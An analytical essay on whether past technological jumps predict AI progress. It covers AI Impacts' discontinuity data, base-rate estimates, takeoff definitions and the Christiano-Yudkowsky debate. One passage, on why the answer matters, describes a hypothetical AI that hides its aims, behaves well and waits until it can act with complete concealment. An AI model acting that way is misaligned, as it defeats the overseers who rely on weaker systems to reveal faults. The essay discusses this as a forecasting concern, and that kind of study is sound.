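# Are Historical Jumps in Technology a Valid Guide to AI Progress?

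## What does it mean to use past technology jumps as a reference class?

A technological discontinuity is a single advance that puts some measure of performance far above its past trend. Nuclear weapons are the best-known example. They increased the energy explosives release per unit of weight by about 7,000 years' worth of earlier progress at once. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence (AI), looked for other cases. By 2020 the group knew of ten events that had each produced a clear jump of more than a century's worth of progress in at least one measure.

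People who expect AI to improve gradually argue that because technologies seldom jump, a jump in AI is unlikely unless there is some special reason for one. Others expect AI to go from modest to overwhelming in a short time, and they doubt that ships, bridges and explosives are much of a guide to machines that think. They usually expect the jump at or near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. AI Impacts began its project with this dispute in mind, planning to use the prevalence of jumps across technologies as a baseline and then adjust it with evidence specific to AI.

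### Inside and outside views

That two-step procedure comes from the psychology of judgement. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a textbook on decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, each member wrote down how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked one of them, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox realised that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the book.

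The members' guesses were an inside view, a prediction based on the details of the case itself, here the outline, the chapters already written and the pace so far. Fox gave them an outside view, a prediction based on how similar cases turned out. The other curriculum teams were the reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to the new one to base a prediction on. The 40 per cent failure rate was the base rate, how often an outcome occurred in that class. A prior is the probability a forecaster assigns before considering evidence about the particular case, and the simplest rule is to set it equal to the base rate.

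After finding the base rate, a forecaster can adjust it for the particular case. Fox also thought the team was slightly below average. If below-average teams had been one and a half times as common among the failures as among the finishers, the odds of failure would rise from 2:3 to 3:3, which raises the probability from 40 to 50 per cent.

Kahneman attributes the forecast's accuracy to luck and argues for the outside view on general grounds, but his argument depends heavily on the reference class being "properly chosen". Kahneman (2007), in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, mentions many difficulties in determining a reference class and treats the textbook as an easy case. AI is a hard case because there is no set of earlier AGI projects to consult. The class has to consist of something else, such as other technologies, other software or past accelerations of the world economy,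 and these may give different base rates.

### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* expresses the size of a discontinuity in years. For a measure that grows by a steady amount, the calculation is:

size = (new value − last value) ÷ past gain per year − years elapsed

Suppose a measure stands at 600 and gains 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development brings it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only 5 years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. This is a moderate discontinuity, which the group defines as 10 to 100 years. A large discontinuity is at least 100 years.

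The subtraction at the end keeps the formula from counting a rise that only makes up for a long stagnation. If the same measure had stayed at 600 for a century and then risen to 800, the formula would give 100 − 100 = 0.

The size of a jump depends on what the past trend was, which the researchers judged for themselves. They generally treated trends as linear or exponential, whichever seemed to fit. They took the average rate between the first and last points of the stretch they had chosen, and assumed a faster trend only after two surprisingly fast points in a row. The choice of curve can decide the result. For example, the steamship *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on the size of Royal Navy battleships, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

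Sparse or erratic data cause a related problem, since almost any new point will miss a line drawn through them. So for each discontinuity, a researcher also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke from it. The group calls the discontinuities that pass this test "robust."

### Jumps, faster growth and fast continuous progress

A discontinuity here is a level jump, a one-time step above the trend, after which progress may well return to its old pace. A growth-rate change is a lasting change in the trend's slope. After the printing press, for example, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. The two sometimes occur together, as when the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of trend in 1956 and average gains rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year. The growth rate can also change without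 a large jump. Shortly after the first jet-propelled car, the pace of land speed records rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year, but no record was as much as ten years ahead of a single linear trend.

A forecaster who extrapolates from the old trend will miss a change in its slope, even if there is no sudden jump. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* gives the industrial revolution as an example, because progress between 1700 and 1800 was a poor guide to progress between 1800 and 1900.

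Progress can also be very fast without breaking any trend. A measure that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade, but its discontinuity is zero throughout because every point is on the trend. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is hardly higher than the one a millimetre away, but the slope is still too dangerous to ski down. The comparison is about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts that AI will take roughly three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

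AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the previous trend, so a field that already moves fast needs a much larger improvement to count as a jump. If some measure of AI doubles every year, a ten-year jump is about a thousandfold increase, and a hundred-year jump is an increase of roughly 10^30. A low base rate for jumps of that size therefore rules out very little about how quickly AI might improve. Someone could accept the historical record in full and still expect the world to be unrecognisable in five years.

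### What counts as a slow takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI of modest influence to AI far more capable than people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. According to Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who summarises the relevant chapter in *Superintelligence 6*, he measured from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

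Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed defining takeoff speed by world output rather than by what AI can do. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. In a fast takeoff, weaker AI has comparatively little effect before very powerful AI appears, and growth jumps from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without a period at around 30 per cent in between.

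"Slow" is a misleading name for this kind of takeoff. At 3 per cent growth, world output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19 per cent a year. If growth runs at 5, 10, 20 and 45 per cent in four successive years, output doubles over that period. If output then doubles again in the fifth year alone, the takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's condition, although only five years separate a fairly ordinary economy from one that doubles annually. Bostrom would call a transition of that length moderate if his definition and Christiano's measured from the same starting point, but they do not.

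Ajeya Cotra makes a similar point about technology on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She imagines AI that automates all the intellectual work of scientists in 2028. On the fast view, software improves itself for some months and then produces centuries' worth of physical technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI cannot improve itself at full speed until machines also do the physical work of making its hardware, but a world like science fiction is still only years away.

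Economic history has almost no precedent for a takeoff faster than a slow one in Christiano's sense. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for any time when world output doubled in some number of years without having previously doubled in four times as many, and found two candidates. In one, output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. The other, less certain because the records are thin, falls between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that includes the beginning of agriculture. The industrial revolution does not qualify. These growth episodes form a different reference class from jumps in ship size and explosives, and they are a more direct precedent for takeoff as Christiano defines it.

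Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a sudden leap, does not accept the terms. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he said that he mainly expects growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until AI kills everyone, with no year of 3,000 per cent growth. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could also develop slowly and fail the output test only because it reaches the economy late.

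### Why the answer matters

The most obvious thing at stake is how much warning people would have. In AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), a podcast interview, Grace said that if a fast intelligence explosion is likely, people may need to prepare in advance for anything they want to happen after it. A slower one would leave time to respond along the way. AI Impacts argues that, in its own field, if a large jump is likely, researchers should study how to prepare or get warning, and spend less effort on projecting when present trends will reach human level. The possibility of jumps also affects how progress should be monitored. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late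 2020s. They want systems that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends.

Gradual progress would also let developers find and correct the faults of a weaker system before they build a stronger one. A large enough jump would remove that chance. Yudkowsky doubts that weaker systems would teach developers the right lessons even if progress were continuous. An AI that can conceal 95 per cent of what its actions mean has good reason to behave well and wait to act until it is certain of complete concealment. Its behaviour may therefore change abruptly even though its ability has grown smoothly. This argument depends on the AI having aims it wants to hide, but it shows that smooth growth in ability does not guarantee useful warnings.

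The speed of AI progress also affects whether one developer could pull decisively ahead. Cotra gives the example of a six-month lead in AI becoming a lead of centuries in weapons technology. If the first transformative AI arrives suddenly, whoever has it controls what happens next, and the technical details have to be right in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that people who expect a slower takeoff should put more of their effort into being able to steer governments and companies. But a six-month lead can also be decisive when progress is fast but continuous, so evidence that jumps are rare is only partly reassuring about concentrated power.

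### Two requirements for a valid comparison

Past technologies can serve as a reference class for AI only if the outcome has the same causes in both cases. This was plainly true of the curriculum teams. Illnesses, divorces and trouble with bureaucracies delayed Kahneman's team, and much the same must have delayed the others. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* cites a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, which is when they said they had finished similar work in the past. The same people were doing the same kind of task, so their past results were an excellent guide.

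Yudkowsky thinks people stretch this lesson too far. In the dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, one speaker objects that Kahneman generalised over cases almost as alike as flips of one coin, while Plato, who uses the outside view to defend a claim about souls, generalises across processes with quite different internal mechanisms. Plato replies that this is just another special reason to exempt a favoured case. His argument about souls is bad, but his reply has some force, because every case differs from earlier ones in some way and anyone can find a difference after seeing an unwelcome base rate.

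One way to judge whether a difference between AI and past technologies matters is to ask how it affects the size of the steps in progress. AI needs to resemble bridges, ships and the rest only in whatever makes progress come in small or large steps. In 1858, the speed of sending a message across the Atlantic jumped by the equivalent of 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, when the first telegraph cable offered an alternative to carrying messages by ship. If jumps tend to come from replacing one physical mechanism with another, the question for AI is whether a replacement of that kind lies ahead, and we can't answer it just by noting that AI is software and a bridge is steel.

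The outcome must also be measured the same way in the past cases and in the new one. A new cotton gin could affect the cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning it and the number of injuries, and a jump in one doesn't imply a jump in the others. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found, on weak evidence, no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. For AI, Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects society. Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied, 24 track a single feature of a product or a basic physical quantity, such as ship size or light intensity, while Christiano defines takeoff by the output of the whole world economy. A forecaster who applies a base rate from those trends to takeoff also needs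 an argument about how capability turns into output.

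## What probability of a jump in AI does the historical record imply?

The 38 trends that AI Impacts studied come from about 21 areas of technology and include the height of the tallest building and the highest temperature at which any material superconducts. Twelve of the trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large robust discontinuity, a clear jump of a century or more. The group found 14 of these jumps, which came from only ten events because some events caused a jump in more than one trend. The ten events were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun (a German cannon that shelled Paris from 75 miles away), the first intercontinental ballistic missile and a ceramic that superconducts at over 90 kelvin.

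Counting every jump of ten years or more, including those from unclear trends, raises the total to 88, across 20 of the 38 trends. Poor data explains much of the increase. Of the 39 jumps that measured a century or more, 25 followed trends too unclear to pass the robustness test. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be over a thousand years ahead of trend, but AI Impacts thinks it may lack records of the machines that came before them.

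The base rate of jumps depends heavily on what their number is divided by. Averaging the separate yearly rates of the trends gives one large robust jump per thousand years. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives only about one per 5,000 years, because a few trends with thousands of years of thin early data contribute most of those years. The rate per new data point is much higher, at 1.4 per cent. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14 per cent of a trend's total progress.

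All these figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps. It started with cases it already suspected, searched online for more and offered the public a bounty for suggestions. It therefore calls its results a "loose upper bound" for similar trends. However, it may have missed some jumps, because it covered only part of the history of some trends.

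The number of jumps found also depended on which measures were chosen. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that four of the ten events come from three trends, all about speed across the Atlantic. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but they did not count in those trends until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then they were roughly four times as fast as the best ocean liners. A researcher tracking only aircraft speed would have seen no such leap in 1919. Even so, Grace ended the project thinking that large jumps were more common than she had believed, partly because many turned up where nobody was looking for them.

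### A less selective sample

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors he thought were unlikely to have had jumps in mind. After reading about each one, he judged that progress had jumped in 19, might have jumped in 13 and probably had not jumped in 18. He rated the jumps in 12 technologies, or 24 per cent of the sample, as big, including powered flight, cheap aluminium, wartime radar and Ford's mass production of cars.

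These are quick judgements, based mostly on Wikipedia articles, and Sempere suspected that his interest in the subject led him to see too many jumps. He guessed that a third of the 12 would turn out to be large and robust under closer study. That leaves 4 in 50, or 8 per cent, which he rounded up to 10. He also thought the robustness test was too strict, because it excludes jumps that probably happened but have poor data, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press.

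A researcher at AI Impacts replied that the 24 per cent and the 32 per cent belong to different stages of the same selection process. AI Impacts had started with technologies that somebody thought might have jumped and dropped the unpromising ones after brief research. It then collected data on the rest, measured the jumps and discarded those that were small or sensitive to the method. Its 32 per cent is the share of promising candidates that remained after measurement. Sempere's 24 per cent is roughly the share of all technologies that would have been promising candidates. Multiplying the two gives 0.24 × 0.32 ≈ 0.08, which agrees with Sempere's guess.

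The researcher also compared the eight technologies covered by both investigations. Sempere rated seven of them as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts found large robust jumps in three, or 43 per cent of the seven. This suggests that a survival rate of 32 per cent is too low. But some of Sempere's entries, such as robotics, are whole fields, which have many chances to contain a jump, so the rate for a single technology could be well below 8 per cent.

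AI is a broad field, so the higher rate may be the right one for it. Sempere checked whether breadth made a difference by sorting his list into 21 broad entries and 29 narrower ones. Big jumps made up 24 per cent of each group, with five among the broad entries and seven among the narrower ones. This is weak evidence because there are so few cases, but it doesn't suggest that AI's breadth should raise the estimate.

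The two samples also treat inventions differently. Sempere counted powered flight, where the measure rose from zero. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes such cases, because every measure that starts at zero has a first step up, and that step equals infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate. Someone who sees AGI as such a first step could argue that the base rate does not cover it. AI Impacts answers that an important new ability should also cause a jump in some broader measure that already existed, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. If so, the base rate could still apply to AGI through that broader measure.

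### The chance of a jump in ten years

A yearly rate becomes a chance over several years by way of the chance that nothing happens:

chance of at least one jump = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)^years

At the average rate per trend, the probability of at least one jump in ten years is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1 per cent. The pooled rate gives 0.2 per cent. Trends that jumped at least once had an average rate of 0.002 a year, so a forecaster who already knew that AI was that kind of technology would estimate 2 per cent.

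Sempere's figures need an extra step, because he estimated separately whether a technology ever jumps and how soon it does so. Measured from the first mention of each technology, the average wait for a big jump was 1,055 years. This implies about 0.001 a year, the same as the average in the other investigation. But people knew of some of these technologies for many centuries before making much progress on them. Sempere therefore left out printing and restarted the clock in 1750, or at the technology's beginning if that came later. The 11 remaining waits range from 13 to 163 years and average 88, which suggests a chance of about 1 per cent a year for technologies that do jump. The ten-year chance is then:

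0.08 × (1 − 0.99^10) ≈ 0.08 × 0.096 ≈ 0.8 per cent

With his rounded 10 per cent in place of 8, the answer is 1 per cent.

This calculation treats AI as if it had just begun, but the field is about 70 years old. If AI has not yet had a large robust jump, it is less likely to be a technology that has them. At 1 per cent a year, about half of the technologies that eventually jump would have done so within 70 years. Adjusting for this lowers the chance that AI ever jumps from 8 per cent to about 4 per cent, and the ten-year chance to about 0.4 per cent. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years' progress in the two AI trends it studied, chess ratings and image recognition, but these are a small part of the field.

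Sempere himself moved in the other direction. He put the chance that AI ever has a large robust jump at 30 per cent, and the yearly chance at 2 per cent if it does:

0.30 × (1 − 0.98^10) ≈ 0.30 × 0.183 ≈ 5.5 per cent

He based these numbers on his experience as a forecaster and on the possibility, which others disputed, that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had been a jump. He did not derive them from the historical sample, so the rise from 1 per cent to 5.5 per cent is his opinion about AI, which the sample neither supports nor contradicts. He expected that more thought could change the numbers substantially.

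Assuming a constant yearly chance of a jump is also a simplification. Sempere mentions that a technology might need some minimum time before it can jump, or that jumps might cluster in the first generation after an invention. His 11 waits are too few to settle this.

### Counting by years or by new records

The same historical jumps imply a much higher probability when the rate is calculated per data point. The yearly rate made a large jump in AI a one-in-a-hundred event. If AI sets 20 new records a year, and each has a 1.4 per cent chance of being a large robust jump, the chance of at least one in a single year is 1 − 0.986^20, or about 25 per cent. Over ten years it is 94 per cent.

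The estimated probability of a jump depends partly on what counts as a record. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) normally counts a model as a new data point if it scores strictly higher than every earlier release. It also runs its analysis on daily values, because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. If a single index of AI ability gets four new records a year instead of 20, the estimated yearly chance of a jump falls from 25 per cent to 5.5. The number of records can fall this way without any change in the technology, simply because companies release models less often or the forecaster includes fewer benchmarks.

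The two rates are far apart because records were rare on the historical trends. The trends averaged 0.001 jumps a year and 0.014 per data point, which implies, very roughly, one new data point every 14 years. A field with 20 a year gets them 280 times as often. The rate per data point carries over to AI only if each AI record is as likely to be a century ahead of trend as a new bridge or ship was.

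That is very hard to believe given the size of the steps involved. If records come every 14 years, an ordinary record adds 14 years of progress. A record 100 years ahead of trend must add 114 years, about eight times as much. If records come 20 times a year, an ordinary one adds less than three weeks of progress, and a jump of 100 years is 2,000 times the ordinary step. A jump of a given number of years therefore requires a more extraordinary step when the data divide progress more finely, so the 25 per cent figure is much too high. To work out by how much, we would need to know the distribution of step sizes, including the small ones, which Grace lists among the questions she had not investigated.

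The yearly rate could instead be too low, since a field with more researchers and money may try more new ideas each year. The historical trends show little sign of this. Most of the jumps came after 1800, when data also became more plentiful, but Grace found no obvious rise in their frequency since then. Seven of the nine events since 1900 that caused robust jumps, including moderate ones, had happened by 1960. At least for one measure of AI, about 1 per cent per decade is a better estimate of the historical rate than 25 per cent per year.

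### Several measures, or one particular moment

People worried about a jump in AI may not care which measure it appears in. If each measure has a 0.1 per cent chance of a jump per year, the chance of a jump within ten years is about 1 per cent for a single measure, 10 per cent for at least one of ten, and 32 per cent for at least one of 38, the number AI Impacts studied. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the measures jump independently. An advance in programming would probably raise scores on many programming tests together, much as a single flight set records for carrying both passengers and military payloads.

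Grace points out that anyone can define arbitrarily many similar trends, so the number of trends that jumped is informative mainly as a fraction of the trends considered. A forecaster who counts a jump in "some measure of AI" can reach almost any probability by adding measures, unless they name the measures in advance.

The probability is lower still if the jump must happen near AGI. This timing matters because a jump that put AI ten or a hundred years ahead of trend in 1995 would have had quite different consequences from one that carried it past human researchers. At the average yearly rate, the chance of a jump in a particular two-year period is only 0.2 per cent.

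But the date of AGI is unknown, and AGI is more naturally a level of ability that AI might reach either in a jump or by ordinary steps. The useful figure is then the share of progress that came from jumps, 14 per cent, which Grace reads as the chance that a given level of progress arrives in a large robust jump. Large robust jumps were four times as common among AI Impacts' trends as Sempere's sample suggests they are among technologies in general (32 per cent against 8). Dividing by four to correct for how the trends were selected gives 3.5 per cent, not far from the 5 per cent that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has used as a starting point.

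This is higher than most of the ten-year figures because it assumes that AI will eventually reach AGI. It is also less reliable, since it averages very different trends. Most of the 38 trends had no large robust jump, while in explosives nearly all the progress by weight came from nuclear weapons.

### A century of progress in a fast-moving field

Every probability so far is for a jump of at least 100 years of progress, or in Sempere's case for something he thought would meet that threshold. Such a jump is large but imaginable for ships and buildings, whereas on a trend as steep as AI's it is too large to imagine.

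Algorithmic efficiency, a common measure of AI progress, is the reduction in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that it improves about sixfold a year, though their estimates range from 1 to 50 times. At sixfold a year, ten years of progress multiplies efficiency by 6^10, or about 60 million, and a hundred years multiplies it by 6^100, or about 10^78. Even at threefold a year, an advance would need to improve efficiency about 59,000 times to equal ten years of progress.

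Training efficiency cannot improve by a factor of 10^78. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, cite an estimate that the largest training run as of mid-2025 used about 4 × 10^26 operations. A new method that matched the resulting model with a single operation would be only about 34 years ahead of a trend of sixfold improvement per year. Efficiency therefore cannot have a large discontinuity while it improves at this rate, and the historical frequency of large discontinuities should not affect forecasts of it.

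The table below shows the same conversion for five of the historical jumps. The last column shows how long a measure that improves sixfold a year would take to make the same proportional gain.

| Jump | Gain over the previous best | Years ahead of its own trend | Time needed at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | about 3 times | 140 | 7 months |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | about 4 times | 351 | 9 months |
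| *Great Eastern* | about 5 times | about 400 | 11 months |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | about 35 times | about 500 | 2 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | about 2,250 times | about 7,000 | 4.3 years |

None of these gains would count as even a moderate discontinuity on a trend as steep as AI's. The historical jumps equalled so many years of progress largely because earlier progress was so slow. The tallest structures took seven thousand years to go from 5 metres to 13, so the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser was bound to be many years ahead of the trend.

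One weakness of the comparison is that a fivefold gain in efficiency is less impressive than a ship five times as heavy. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability and found that ability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so each fivefold gain in efficiency adds only a fixed amount of ability. But the thresholds are still remote on this scale. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so a ten-year jump would be 5.5 units in one release, more than five times the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

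Their scale also corresponds fairly well to the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. On the trend that Ho and colleagues found, this length doubles about every five months, or 24 times in ten years, which multiplies it by about 17 million. A jump would therefore only just qualify as a moderate discontinuity if an AI that could do one-hour tasks were followed directly by one that could do tasks of more than 8,000 working years.

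### Jumps too small to enter the record

A jump equal to two or three years of AI progress would be serious. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, such a jump would multiply it by 36 or 216. In ability, the jump would be at least as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which took the industry more than two years to close. But it falls below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, so there is no historical base rate for jumps of this size. Trends with a new data point every 14 years could hardly provide one, because they do not show year-to-year changes.

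AI has already had a consequential jump that was much smaller than a moderate discontinuity. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which its *System Card* (2026) described as showing "a striking leap" in many benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit flaws in software. It estimated that the model was 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. That is about a seventeenth of a moderate discontinuity. Anthropic still thought the model dangerous enough to start a programme worth over $100 million to secure critical software.

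In May 2026, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 262 per cent above its 2025 baseline. Some of that rise may come from spending on the search for them, and Epoch AI is unsure how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding flaws. There is stronger evidence that it was much better at exploiting them. Whatever each factor contributed, a lead of well under two years was enough to change what defenders had to do.

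The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was a jump of similar size. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024 and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 2.16 that September. The best models had been gaining 0.352 units a year before the trend broke in spring 2024. At that rate, the difference between the two scores was a year's progress in about three months, so o1-mini was roughly nine months ahead of that pace. Against the faster average of 0.55 units a year, it was only about five months ahead.

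A lead of that size can mark the start of faster progress. On three of the four measures that Epoch AI studied, reasoning models brought both a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Past technologies often followed the same pattern. Grace found sharp changes in the growth rate of 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a jump of several months could signal much faster progress to come, even though the jump itself would be far too small to appear in a list like hers.

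A sudden increase in spending would also be hard to detect by measuring jumps in years of progress. Rohin Shah considered a hypothetical American crash programme that had been running for five years without forecasters knowing, and finished the next day. He put its cost at about $1 trillion, when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. Compute was then growing more than tenfold a year, so this ten-thousandfold increase amounted to slightly under four years of progress. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the same increase is worth 6.6 years, which is still below the ten-year threshold.

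Berg and Ho made a more detailed estimate in July 2025, for a national project that would spend about as large a share of American output as the Apollo programme did at its peak. They concluded that by the end of 2027 the project could train a model with about 500 times as much computation as the largest model that existed when they made the estimate. At the trend rate of fourfold growth a year, that increase would take about four and a half years instead of two and a half. Even if everything went well, the project would therefore be about two years ahead of trend, which is a fifth of a moderate discontinuity. The estimate assumes strong political support and no war that interrupts the supply of chips, and it leaves out the time that developers need for test runs before training at such a scale.

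## Why do proponents of slow takeoff think the record applies to AI?

Paul Christiano's case for a slow takeoff is largely an attempt to say why technologies seldom jump and why the same should hold for AI. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. It is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than to work out how to build the thing itself.
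2. If many people are trying to build it, someone will therefore finish a slightly worse version first.
3. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would be nearly as useful, both for economic growth and for war.
4. So the slightly worse AI will come first, and it will already have transformed the world by the time the better one appears.

By the same reasoning, the slightly worse AI should have had a slightly worse predecessor of its own, and so on back to the present. Christiano therefore expects a period of unusually fast growth before the fastest growth begins.

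Christiano gives an economic argument in a passage he and Yudkowsky later debated. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because six months of profits would have been enormous. A military rival could also have spent less, sooner, on a smaller advantage and used it to seize what the company had.

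Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, credits this reasoning with "a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception". He is talking about jumps in usefulness. AI Impacts found ten events that each produced a jump of more than a century, but many of the known jumps were in things that mattered little. Early in its project, AI Impacts reviewed the jumps it had documented and thought nuclear weapons were arguably very important, but not high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars or somewhat faster aeroplanes. The transatlantic telegraph is harder to dismiss, since ships offered nothing close to it.

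AI Impacts has also described a pattern in which the first version of a major new technology almost always has very low practical value, and the technology then improves very quickly. It has not checked rigorously how widely this pattern holds. The low initial value fits Christiano's argument. The quick improvement is less comforting, because it could leave people little time between a feeble first version and a powerful later one.

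The record could be relevant to AI even if Christiano is wrong about why jumps are rare. In a discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Rohin Shah supposes that in a great many fields new discoveries hardly ever have an immediate impact. He thinks it would be reasonable to infer that this pattern has an unidentified cause, and to expect that cause to operate in AI until there is evidence that it doesn't. He considers this at least as reasonable as concluding that every field has its own facts and nothing carries over to AI. Richard Ngo adds that past technologies are informative about the people who develop them. If great leaps of insight are rare, AGI is more likely to come by a route that doesn't require them.

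An unidentified cause of smooth progress is a weak basis for a forecast, though, because nobody can check whether it also applies to AI. Proponents of slow takeoff have a better case if they can say what the cause is.

### Competition, payoffs and bottlenecks

Competition tends to use up easy gains. An AI project may improve enormously when its developers learn of a technique they had missed. Christiano expects this to happen all the time, but not to the leading projects, because they have already found the easy improvements. He expects large improvements to take more work in fields that more people have searched, and he considers this an extremely strong regularity in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors.

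Yudkowsky doubts that competitors are so efficient. In a September 2021 discussion with Christiano and Cotra, he cited the sharp falls in financial markets over Evergrande, a Chinese company whose troubles he had read about several weeks earlier. If even professional traders react late and abruptly, he argued, we should not expect wise investment to make AI's economic effects arrive early and smoothly. The example was weak, because the market had fallen only 1.5 per cent between Friday and Tuesday, after drifting down 2.5 per cent over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky agreed that a move of about 2 per cent was close to noise and said he had wider swings in mind.

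Christiano thought that the chip maker Nvidia was selling its processors for about ten times what they would cost without its lead over competitors. He expected rivals to erode that margin and Nvidia to lose value relative to other companies exposed to AI, although he had just lost a similar bet. By late October 2024, Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world. A lasting lead is not the same as a jump in technology, but competitors can evidently fail for years to capture very large profits.

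Competition should also smooth progress by drawing effort towards large payoffs, even when a technology's value jumps at a threshold. Boats, for example, can improve steadily for centuries and then abruptly become more valuable when one can reach the next island. AI Impacts uses an imaginary gun to explain how competition smooths such jumps. Suppose guns now fire at 100 metres per second, and one that fires at just over 500 would be a hundred times as useful as one that fires at just under 500. Manufacturers who know this will start selling the faster gun as soon as they can make it for slightly less than a hundred times the cost of the slower one, long before it is cheap. Buyers then get a gun a hundred times as useful for nearly a hundred times the price, so value for money hardly changes.

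But the speed of the best gun jumps from 100 to over 500 metres per second. The effort that makes value for money improve smoothly can therefore make technical performance jump. If AGI has such a payoff threshold, then by this argument the first system will be very capable and very expensive, which is less reassuring than gradual progress in ability.

AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and does not know how well the evidence supports it. The argument fits nuclear weapons only at first. According to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, those made during the Second World War cost about as much per death as firebombing, even including development, but by 1950 they were ten times cheaper. The argument also depends on manufacturers being able to foresee the payoff. This may be true of AGI, since Christiano expects people to foresee it and invest heavily, and Yudkowsky also expects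 someone to build it on purpose.

Bottlenecks can also limit the effect of a breakthrough. If a job has ten one-hour stages and a new machine does one of them a hundred times as fast, the whole job still takes 9.01 hours, which is only 11 per cent faster. Someone has to improve each of the other nine stages before the job becomes much quicker.

Progress is also smoother when different approaches can replace each other, because total progress is then the sum of many contributions. If 100 independent projects each add one unit on average, with a standard deviation of one unit, the total averages 100 with a standard deviation of only 10, so one lucky project makes little difference. The effect is weaker in practice because AI projects share ideas and tend to succeed or fail together.

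But bottlenecks can also cause a jump. If machines have already made nine of the ten stages a hundred times as fast, the job takes 1.09 hours, nearly all of it spent on the remaining stage. Speeding up that stage by the same factor cuts the total to 0.1 hours, which makes the job about eleven times as fast. Similarly, Yudkowsky thinks a car that can handle 99 per cent of road situations by itself is almost worthless economically.

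Christiano expects developers to work around such a bottleneck before they remove it. He thinks people will be contributing only modestly to a process by the time machines replace them completely, so replacing them will not cause a large jump in output. Competition should help, because developers gain the most from improving the slowest stage. This works only if effort can speed up that stage, and it may not if the stage depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

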